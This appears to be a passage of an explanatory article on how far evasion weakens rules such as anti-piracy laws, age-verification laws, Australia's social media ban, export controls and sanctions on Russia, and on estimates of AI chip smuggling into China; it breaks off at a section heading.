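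Match-fixing for gamblers is harder to measure this way because a gambler can bribe a player in any match, or pay for a single event within one, so researchers cannot predict where to look. They can search for unusual betting instead, but the number of suspicious matches, like any count of people caught, depends partly on the monitoring, such as how many bookmakers share their records.

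## What happens when internet users can easily get around a law?

Unlike athletes, who compete in front of officials, most internet users are anonymous to the people who make the rules, and they can often get around a rule in minutes, at little cost. Many don't have to break the rule, because a foreign website that doesn't obey it offers much the same thing. Research on illegal downloads, pornography and social media gives some idea of how much of a rule's effect remains when people can avoid it this easily, and how long that effect lasts.

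### Illegal downloads in Sweden

On 1 April 2009 a new Swedish law let copyright holders ask a court to make an internet provider reveal who was sharing their music or films. Internet traffic in Sweden fell by 40% overnight. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which did not change their laws at that time. It estimated that the law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% over the first six months, but that both effects then almost disappeared.

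Total traffic is a useful measure because people may lie about illegal downloads in a survey, but they can't hide the data they use. Traffic also includes email, web pages and other uses that the law did not affect, so piracy must have fallen by a larger percentage than traffic. The working paper *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010) estimated that traffic fell by 18%. If file sharing made up half of all traffic before the law, roughly its share in Germany, piracy fell by about 37%.

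The working paper also finds that the effect faded quickly. The law reduced traffic by 22.5% in its first three months, 14.3% in the next three, and a statistically insignificant 1.5% in the three after that. The average reduction over the nine months was about 13%, so an evaluation that stopped in June would have made the law look nearly twice as effective as it was over the full period.

Adermon and Liang blame weak enforcement. By the time of the working paper, copyright holders had brought only a few cases and had not yet obtained any names, because every case had been appealed. The trial of the operators of The Pirate Bay, a large file-sharing site based in Sweden, may also have contributed to the initial scare. It ended in convictions on 17 April.

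Traffic is a less reliable measure of piracy in the later months, because people who switched to legal streaming services such as Spotify still used a lot of data. Adermon and Liang estimate, though imprecisely, that digital music sales in the last quarter of 2009 were still about twice what they would have been without the law. In a 2010 survey of Swedes who were downloading less than the year before, 56% gave Spotify as a reason and 34% gave the law. The law may have had a lasting effect by sending people to Spotify, but Spotify already existed and would probably have attracted many of them anyway.

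### Warnings in France

France's Hadopi law of 2009 set up an agency to send warnings to people who shared files illegally. After a third offence within a year, a court could suspend their internet connection for up to a month. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared the four largest record companies' iTunes sales in France with their iTunes sales in five other European countries. They estimated that the law raised French sales by 22–25%.

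Sales in France began to rise relative to those in the other countries in March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and Google searches for its name jumped. The agency did not send its first warning until September 2010 and had punished no one by May 2011, when the data ended. If the law caused the rise, it did so through publicity and the fear of punishment. The gap between France and the other countries may have narrowed towards the end, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

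Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* (2012) argued that the popularity of the iPhone explained the extra iTunes sales. Danaher and colleagues replied that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in France as in the comparison countries, and that sales had not risen comparably in Spain, where ownership grew fastest. They also found that sales rose by 30% for rap and hip hop, which French listeners pirated most, by 17% for rock and pop, and by 7% for the least pirated genres, such as classical and jazz. One would expect this pattern if the law reduced piracy, but the differences between genres were not statistically significant. The record companies supplied the data, and their trade body, the IFPI, paid Danaher to present the results. This is no reason to dismiss the study, but it makes independent evidence more valuable.

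An independent survey of French internet users, reported in Boing Boing's *Study* (2014), was less encouraging. It found that 37.6% of respondents admitted to downloading illegally. The file-sharing networks that the agency monitored were used by 22%, while 30% used other channels. People who knew more about the monitoring were no less likely to download illegally, and the researchers found signs that these people had moved from the monitored networks to unmonitored channels.

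The two studies don't contradict each other. The survey compared French people with one another, so it could not detect an effect that the publicity had on everybody. Heavy downloaders also have the most reason to learn about the monitoring, which could hide any deterrent effect. The IFPI reported that the use of file-sharing networks in France fell by 26% after the law, but the survey casts doubt on that figure as a measure of the law's effect, since some users probably just changed their method.

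### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to check that visitors were adults, using official identification or something similar. By January 2026, 25 US states had such laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the one in Texas. Pornhub, the largest site, checks ages in Louisiana and blocks all visitors from nearly every other state with a law. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and ignored the laws. People can also get past Pornhub's block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else.

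*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg et al., 2026) used synthetic control to compare Google searches in states that had passed age verification laws and states that had not. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than they would have been without the laws. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

The 51 and 48 percent figures apply to different totals, so subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that the laws did almost nothing. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), reports that Pornhub used to get about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the table starts with 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos.

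| | Without the law | With the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for Pornhub | 300 | 147 | −153 |
| Searches for XVideos | 100 | 148 | +48 |
| Both sites | 400 | 295 | −105 |

The fall of 153 is the *gross effect*, the change in the activity that the rule restricts. The *net effect* also counts the displacement:

net effect = fall in the restricted activity − rise in its substitutes

The net effect here is 153 − 48 = 105 searches, which is about two-thirds of the gross effect and only 26% of the 400 searches that people would have made for the two sites. Somebody who looked only at Pornhub would have seen a fall of 51%.

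Even 26% is probably too high. The two sites make up only about 40% of the market, so some people may have moved to other sites that did not check ages. Google also locates searches by internet address, which a VPN disguises. A Texan who uses a VPN to reach Pornhub through California is missing from the Texan figures and may be counted in the Californian ones, much as a smuggled chip can be counted in a neighbouring country's imports.

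### Counting the people who used a VPN

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 US internet users who had let a research company track their devices. Because the company tracked the devices themselves and knew where the users lived, a VPN could not hide their visits or make them seem to come from another state. They compared states where Pornhub had just shut down access with states where it had not. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people would otherwise have spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites.

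| | Without the law | With the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying sites, without a VPN | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Complying sites, through a VPN | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| Sites that ignored the law | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The law reduced time on complying sites by 20 hours, but those sites' records would show a 50-hour drop if they counted only visits that seemed to come from the affected states. Ten of the 20 hours went to sites that ignored the law, so people spent only ten hours less on pornography sites overall, a fifth of the drop in the complying sites' records. Time on Pornhub alone fell by 54%.

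The split between VPN use and other explanations is less certain than the total. Brown and colleagues assumed that nearly all the time people still spent on complying sites came through VPNs, which they did not observe directly. Some of that time may have come from people who opened Pornhub's page, saw the notice about the block and left, or from devices that the researchers had assigned to the wrong state. Both errors would exaggerate VPN use and understate the overall reduction. However, the estimates barely changed when Brown and colleagues used a sample with more accurate data on each device's state.

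In the earlier version of their study, Lang and colleagues found that more than half of the extra searches for VPNs in the first three months came in the first month. People may have kept using VPNs after that, since someone who has installed one has no need to search for it again. In the browsing records that Brown and colleagues studied, the drop in time spent on Pornhub stayed about the same size after the first week, but they followed each state for only about two months.

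The biggest limitation is that the browsing data covers only adults, while the laws are meant to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44 did, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which might suggest that teenagers would also get around a block. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which suggests the opposite. The data also leaves out private browsing and comes mostly from desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. The 10% is a believable estimate of how much less pornography these adults watched on the tracked devices, but it doesn't show how well the laws protect children. A government that wants to leave adults alone may even consider that drop undesirable.

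### Australia's minimum age for social media

In December 2025, Australia banned children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms. Platforms that systematically fail to keep them out face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but the law carries no penalties for users, as the Becker Friedman Institute points out.

By 30 November 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had blocked 1,536,000 accounts that it judged to belong to under-16s, according to GeekRadar's *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule* (2026). This figure counts blocked accounts, not children who stopped using social media. One child can have several accounts, and a child who opens a new account after losing the first may be counted twice. The total could therefore grow because children are getting around the ban.

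The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again in March and April 2026, when 803 took part. The first two rows of the table come from EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The third row is the difference between the first two.

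| Share of children | Before the ban | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used a platform only without an account | 33.5% | 39.4% |

The share of children with accounts fell by 10.3 percentage points, but the share using the platforms fell by only 4.4 points. More than half of the fall in account ownership was therefore displacement, with children using the same platforms without an account. Holt (2026) also reported in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, but this is displacement only if the ban raised that figure. There was no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots.

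None of these figures measures time spent on social media. Suppose that 86 out of 100 children used it for two hours a day before the ban, or 172 hours in total. If 82 of them still use it, but for an hour and a half, the total falls 28% to 123 hours. If those 82 average 2.1 hours, the total doesn't change. Either would fit the survey's small fall in the number of users. Children without accounts can't post or message their friends, so they may well spend less time on the platforms, but researchers would need browsing records like those in the pornography study to find out. The survey also only compares use before and after the ban, so part of the fall may have had other causes.

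An independent study suggests that some of the early effect has already faded. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, surveyed Australian teenagers in March and April and again in June. According to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban in the first survey and only 6% in the second. About half of the teenagers in the second survey had not taken part in the first, so a different mix of people may explain some of the drop, but the drop is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

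The 27% includes teenagers who would not have used social media anyway, so it does not measure the ban's effect. It also isn't directly comparable with the regulator's figures, which include children as young as ten. The fall since then is more informative. The teenagers said that two out of three of their peers would have to comply before they would, and they saw those who complied as less popular. With compliance at 27%, most of those who had quit social media had friends who were still using it, and a strong reason to go back.

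The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine. If the platforms removed so many accounts that most of a teenager's friends were gone, the teenager would have less reason to stay, and the ban could have a much larger effect than it did in its first six months.

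## What do smuggling prices and rerouted trade reveal about export controls?

Unlike an internet user, who can get around an age check at almost no cost, a factory that needs a banned machine usually has to pay a middleman, and the price it pays is evidence about the control. If evasion were free, competition among traders would bring the machine's price down to its ordinary level. When buyers keep paying extra, evasion must be costly, and some buyers who would have paid the ordinary price have probably bought less or gone without. The extra amount, as a percentage of the ordinary price, is the *smuggling premium*.

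### From a price to a quantity

To turn the premium into an estimate of lost purchases, economists often assume that demand follows this curve:

Q = A × P^ε

Q is the quantity buyers purchase, P is the price, and A is the strength of demand, which depends on factors like the number of buyers and their wealth. The exponent ε (epsilon) is the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. It is normally negative. At −0.5, a 1% price rise cuts purchases by about 0.5%.

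Let P0 and Q0 be the price and quantity without the control, and P1 and Q1 the price and quantity with it. Then Q0 = A × P0^ε and Q1 = A × P1^ε. Dividing Q1 by Q0 cancels out A:

Q1/Q0 = (P1/P0)^ε

If smuggled goods cost 50% more than usual and the elasticity is −1, then Q1/Q0 is 1.5^−1, or 0.67, so the control has cut purchases by a third. The table shows the cut for other values.

| Smuggling premium | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1 | Elasticity −2 |
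|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% | 33% | 56% |
| 100% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

A 50% premium could therefore mean a cut of 18% or of 56%, and the price alone can't show which.

The smuggling premium can stay small even if sales of the banned machine collapse, so a small premium doesn't prove that a control is weak. If a domestic machine is almost as good as the banned one, nobody will pay much extra for a smuggled one. Demand for the banned machine is then elastic and many buyers switch to the domestic one, but their factories may lose little. If nobody can evade a control, there is no smuggling price to observe.

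### When the premium misleads

The formula assumes that anyone willing to pay P1 can buy, but smugglers often sell only to people they trust, and the buyers they turn away don't affect the price. When smugglers ration their goods like this, the control has cut purchases by more than the formula implies.

Smuggled goods also tend to come without a warranty, spare parts or technical support. Suppose a machine normally costs $30,000, of which the support is worth $3,000 to the buyer, and a smuggler sells it without support for $36,000. The buyer is paying $36,000 for a machine worth $27,000 without support, so the real premium is 33%, not the 20% found by comparing the two prices. With an elasticity of −1, the control has cut purchases by 25% rather than 17%.

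Differences in quality can bias the estimate in either direction. Smugglers may sell used or outdated machines, which makes the average price look too low. They may also favour the most expensive models, because a cheap machine can be just as risky to smuggle, and that makes the average look too high.

Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to the control. A worldwide shortage makes goods more expensive everywhere, so P0 should be the price in unrestricted countries at the same time, not the price before the control began. If demand in the restricted country surges, A changes too. The formula then gives purchases under the control as a share of what buyers would have bought during the surge without the control, not of what they bought the year before.

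### How evasion distorts the elasticity

Researchers usually estimate elasticities from earlier changes in prices or taxes, and evasion can distort those estimates too. Demir and Javorcik (2018), in *Forensics, Elasticities and Benford's Law*, studied a Turkish tax on goods that importers bought on credit. In October 2011 the government unexpectedly raised it from 3% to 6% of the value of the goods. The estimated elasticity of imports, leaving out the minus sign, was about 2.2 before the increase and below 0.4 afterwards.

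Turkish buyers probably still cared about prices. Some importers seem to have declared less than they paid, perhaps by showing customs officers an invoice for a lower amount with the same number as the real one. The gap between other countries' export records and Turkey's import records widened most for goods that importers had usually bought on credit. An importer who evades a tax increase has little reason to buy less, so a researcher who assumes that everyone paid the tax will conclude that demand hardly responds to price. The extra evasion had disappeared a year later, probably because importers had found other ways to finance their purchases.

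An elasticity estimate that is too close to zero makes an export control look weaker than it is. A 50% premium implies that a control cut purchases by 15% if the elasticity is 0.4, but by 59% if it is 2.2. The Turkish figure of 2.2 wouldn't suit every product, since elasticity depends on how easily buyers can find an alternative.

### How much of its lost trade Russia replaced

Western countries and their allies restricted exports to Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The bans covered goods that had made up 36% of the value of Russia's imports. China, Turkey and many other countries did not join. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, compiled a list of about 72,000 banned combinations of product and exporting country and matched it with Russian customs records up to the end of 2023. They used difference-in-differences to compare banned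 and permitted trade, allowing for changes in demand for each product and in each country's overall trade with Russia.

Russia's imports of products from the countries that had banned their export fell by 62% relative to other imports, although a December 2025 version by Egorov and colleagues lowers this estimate to 55%. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by about 150%. Both versions estimate that total imports of these products fell by 27%.

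Egorov and colleagues conclude that other suppliers made up for about half of the loss, but the 62% is a fall in the sanctioning countries' sales, while the 27% is a fall in Russia's total imports. If the sanctioning countries had supplied half of Russia's imports of a product, a 62% fall in their sales would have reduced the total by 31%. A final fall of 27% would then mean that other suppliers had replaced only about an eighth of the loss. They would have replaced half only if the sanctioning countries had supplied nearly nine-tenths of Russia's imports of the product. This arithmetic is rough because the percentages are averages over thousands of products of very different sizes.

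In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) measured the replacement in dollars. They sorted goods by brand because many Western-brand products are made in China. Between 2021 and 2023, traders in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western-brand industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Neutral brands, such as Chinese ones, replaced another 39% for industrial goods and 23% for dual-use goods. That leaves a loss of around 40% for industrial goods and nearly 60% for dual-use goods. The true shortfall may have been larger, because a country at war would have wanted more of these goods than it bought in 2021. Some of the growth in Chinese brands might have happened without the bans.

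The evidence on military goods is contradictory. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, found that other countries had fully replaced the lost volume for 37% of sanctioned products, and for 73% of products on a European list of items important to Russian weapons. But they found the same for 33% of unsanctioned products, so much of the shift in suppliers was not specific to banned goods.

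Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, reached the opposite conclusion about 50 types of war-critical goods. They report that the value of Russia's imports fell by more than half for an extended period, even though Russia needed more of these goods. They used exporting countries' records, which are missing for the United Arab Emirates and incomplete for Hong Kong, but they estimate that the records cover 97–98% of the trade. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, gives five examples, including processors and transistors, whose value fell between 2021 and 2024 in both Russian and foreign records. Counting products gives a minor component the same weight as processors, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Emlinger and Lefebvre also found that Russia spent more on strategic goods than before, so at least one of the two datasets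 must be misleading about the total.

Russian company accounts can help test whether smuggling replaced banned imports, without relying on trade records. According to Egorov and colleagues, firms that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to other firms in the same industry, and science and technology firms lost about 20%. If unrecorded smuggling had replaced everything, those firms should not have shrunk. Competitors taking their customers could explain part of the difference, but the December version reports that competitors and new firms did not make up for the lost output.

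### The routes and the delay

Exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that the increase was large for some products but only a small fraction of the fall in direct exports to Russia. In *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (2025), Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found that about half of the abnormal exports from the European Union and the United Kingdom to these countries were goods sent through Russia that never reached their destination. A European exporter's records would show a legal sale to Kyrgyzstan even though the goods had stayed in Russia.

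Rerouting is harder to measure in larger trading centres. Risinger and Hilgenstock point out that Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates buy so much from the sanctioning countries that nobody can tell from the totals how much of any increase went on to Russia. A small increase that is obvious in Kyrgyzstan's trade would be hard to notice in Hong Kong's, so the places where rerouting is easiest to see may not be the ones that handle the most of it. Hong Kong took over much of the supply of processors and other integrated circuits to Russia, which could mean that Western chips were still arriving by a longer route.

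New routes took time to develop. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the share of Western-brand goods sold by neutral traders began to rise in the second month after the sanctions and levelled off only in mid-2023, more than a year later. Almost a quarter of Western-brand imports came through combinations of brand, product and exporting country that had not appeared in the records before. Egorov and colleagues found that the rise in sales from friendly countries became statistically clear about four months after each ban. Firms could have covered some of the gap from their stocks, but those that had depended on banned goods were still doing worse than others in 2023.

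### What the replacements cost

Estimates of how much more Russia pays range from nothing to 300%, largely because researchers compare different prices. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that the prices of sanctioned goods had risen, often drastically, even when the goods came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), Korhonen and Simola's study estimates that Chinese exporters raised their prices for these goods by 87% for Russian buyers from 2021 to 2024, but by only 9% for others. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) instead describes the 9% as the rise in what Russia paid other countries.

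Ma also reports the study's example of ball bearings. Between 2021 and 2024, China's exports to Russia rose by 76% in value but fell by 13% in quantity, so the price per unit doubled. With an elasticity of −1, a doubled price would mean that Russian buyers bought half as many Chinese bearings as they would have at the old price. The 13% fall would therefore greatly understate the cut, because the war and the loss of Western suppliers had raised demand for Chinese bearings. Part of the price rise may reflect better bearings, if factories that used to buy German ones now choose the best Chinese models.

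Egorov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the value per kilogram of sanctioned products rose no faster than that of other products. A switch to cheaper suppliers could explain this. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculated that, before the war, goods from the sanctioning countries cost 78% more on average than those from other countries. Suppose a factory used to buy a German pump for $178 when a Chinese one cost $100. If it now has to buy the Chinese pump for $150, it pays 16% less per pump, even though the price of the Chinese pump has risen by half. Simola cites Russian surveys in which the substitutes were often of lower quality, so a steady average price can hide both a mark-up and a worse product.

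Emlinger and Lefebvre compared prices for the same product from the same country and found that they rose 13% on average, but 122% for strategic goods. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the increase to larger profits for sellers, as transport and insurance costs rose by only about 3%. Chupilkin and colleagues found that Western-brand goods became about 25% more expensive relative to neutral brands of the same product. The full mark-up may be larger, because buyers who switched to neutral brands probably pushed up those prices too.

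The 300% figure comes from Risinger and Hilgenstock and measures how much more Russia pays China for war-critical goods than China's other customers do. Russia's premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined. Both figures can be right because China usually charges less than the world price. If China sells a part to others for $10 and to Russia for $40, while the average world price is $30, Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia was already paying China more than other customers did in 2021, so the controls can't explain the whole premium. Risinger and Hilgenstock stress that their results depend heavily on the method, and they make no claim about causes.

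Even a reliable estimate of the price premium doesn't show that Russia's army ran short of parts. Egorov and colleagues found no fall in imports of critical components that Ukrainian intelligence had identified as relevant to Russian weapons. A missile maker needs few chips, can't do without them, and will pay almost any price, so its price elasticity of demand is close to zero. If the elasticity were −0.1, a 122% price rise would cut purchases by only 8%, compared with 55% at an elasticity of −1. For these parts, the controls seem to have acted mainly as a tax. They had more effect on the wider military supply chain, since firms with military contracts lost access to banned products about as much as other firms did.

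### The Cold War controls

The price method is of little use for studying the controls on the Soviet Union, because the Soviets often stole technology instead of buying it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article comparing CoCom with today's controls on China, about 1,000 Soviet intelligence agents were working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. That effort was a burden the controls imposed on the Soviet Union, though some of the spying would have happened anyway, since companies don't sell all their secrets.

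Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both estimates came from officials with an interest in strict controls. If the later one is right, acquiring Western technology saved the Soviets about six years, which suggests that withholding it had delayed them significantly.

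The best-known violation also suggests that the controls had been working. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which US intelligence discovered in 1987. If the Soviets could have made such propellers without the machines, they would have had little reason to buy them. But we can't tell from this sale how long the controls had held the Soviets back, because French firms had already sold them similar equipment. The rule had deterred Toshiba Machine, which refused Soviet requests until it learned of the French sales.

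Scholars disagree about how much CoCom mattered, mainly because the Soviet economy would probably have lagged behind even without it. Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Chris Miller emphasises that the Soviets copied Western products that were out of date by the time the copies were ready. The Soviet chemical industry gives some idea of what freer access might have achieved. It imported a lot of Western equipment but still depended on foreign suppliers, and managers at one plant made British exporters rewrite the instructions for opening a valve. However, the Soviet military was better at using new technology than civilian industry was, so controls could have delayed weapons even if they made little difference to the rest of the economy. There was no similar country without controls to compare the Soviet Union with. *Hard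 Then, Harder Now* concludes that the controls probably mattered but that Soviet inefficiency may have mattered more, and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

### Arms embargoes and share prices

Investors may know about violations that trade records miss. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010), Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara studied how arms manufacturers' share prices reacted when fighting suddenly worsened or eased in countries under an arms embargo. Worse fighting should benefit a company that sells illegally, because demand for its weapons rises. It should not benefit a company that obeys the embargo, and may hurt it, because the embargo will probably last longer, delaying legal sales.

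"Detecting Illegal Arms Trade" found that worse fighting in countries under arms embargo raised the share prices of arms companies based in countries with more corruption and less openness about the arms trade, where illegal sales carried less legal and reputational risk. This suggests that some companies were breaking embargoes. But a war can also lead neighbouring countries to buy more weapons legally, and investors may expect some companies to benefit more than others. The method also works only for publicly traded companies, which leaves out many arms dealers.

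Chupilkin and colleagues report that Baronchelli and colleagues found no sign in trade records that the neighbours of countries under small-arms embargoes were helping them evade the rules. The two results are compatible, since illegal weapons may never appear in official records or may not pass through a neighbouring country. Neither study can show how many more weapons the embargoed countries would have bought if the sales had been legal.

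## How many restricted chips have reached China?

No customs service publishes a figure for smuggled AI chips, so analysts piece one together from indictments, news investigations, sellers' claims and trade records.

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. That stopped sales of Nvidia's A100, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese buyers, with about the same processing power but slower connections to other chips. The government restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the much weaker H20 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*) until the US government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power,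 and it set the licensing terms in a January 2026 rule. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, or to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

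Chips differ greatly in power, so analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the number of simple calculations that one Nvidia H100 can do per second. An H20 counts as about 0.15, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory speed, so it can understate how useful a chip is for some tasks. ChinaTalk points out that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished AI models because it has fast memory.

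The most detailed estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice US rules generally allowed at the time.

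### A list of alleged cases

Epoch AI began by using indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 to list 12 alleged diversions of chips to China, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The smallest case involved a college student with six A100s. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which two, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000.

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers for data centres. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that people at Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that had no room for most of them, and that most went to China through brokers. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. Grunewald cites reports that OBON, a Bangkok company, received the servers. Running them all would have taken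 more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the allegation that many of the servers went elsewhere, but doesn't show that they went to China.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is weaker. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It also rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's list includes the other 50,000 as allegedly diverted or missing.

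Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said that it had visited more of the company's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many it found in the warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia's later count is right, Megaspeed's entry, the second largest on the list, should be close to zero. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but chips that auditors cannot find are not necessarily in China.

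Grunewald cites two people who know a former Megaspeed executive and say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. That is more than all 12 cases on Epoch AI's list combined. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged this in public before. He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's inspectors had got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets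 Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public when he said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. He replied that he had believed what he said. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

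Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it contradicts his earlier position and hurts his company. It adds little to estimates of how many chips were smuggled, because Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and cloud companies, and Huang told senators that the company cannot control how they move through the supply chain. His beliefs about Megaspeed in 2025 matter a great deal to investigators, but they aren't evidence of where the chips went.

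### Allowing for cases that nobody found

Some smugglers have presumably escaped both prosecutors and journalists, so Epoch AI divided the number of chips in known cases by a detection rate. Nobody has measured this rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although a note to its report gives the upper limit as 60%. It based the middle of this range on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%, which Dyck and colleagues derived from the collapse of Arthur Andersen). It chose fraud over drug smuggling as a model because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier deals, while customs officers who seize a parcel of drugs learn only about that parcel.

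The second column of the table divides the whole list by three possible detection rates. The third column applies rough versions of Epoch AI's discounts first, then divides by the same rates.

| Assumed detection rate | All 282,000 on the list | About 153,000 after discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The second column is too high at any detection rate because some of the allegations may be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips, went to China. Using the midpoints of these ranges reduces the list's total to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumed that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to about 153,000. Its simulation for this half of the estimate gave a median of 530,000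 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the figures in the third column.

The borrowed detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Dyck and colleagues estimated the share of fraudulent companies that people catch, but Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled chips that investigators find, and a few huge schemes could make the two very different. Suppose one smuggler moves 80,000 chips and nine others move 1,000 each. If investigators catch only the biggest smuggler, they have found 10% of the smugglers but about 90% of the chips. If big schemes are easier to spot, the 25% rate is too low and the total is smaller than Epoch AI estimates.

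On the other hand, investigations take time. The US government put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the case became public, and similar cases from 2025 may still be secret. If so, the true detection rate is lower and the total is larger. It's hard to tell which error is bigger, so the wide range is reasonable.

The result depends more on the detection rate than on any one allegation. In the rough calculation, clearing Megaspeed completely would lower the middle figure from about 610,000 to about 430,000, while confirming that all 50,000 of its missing chips reached China would raise it to about 790,000. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 80% divides the result by eight.

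### Counting the sellers in China

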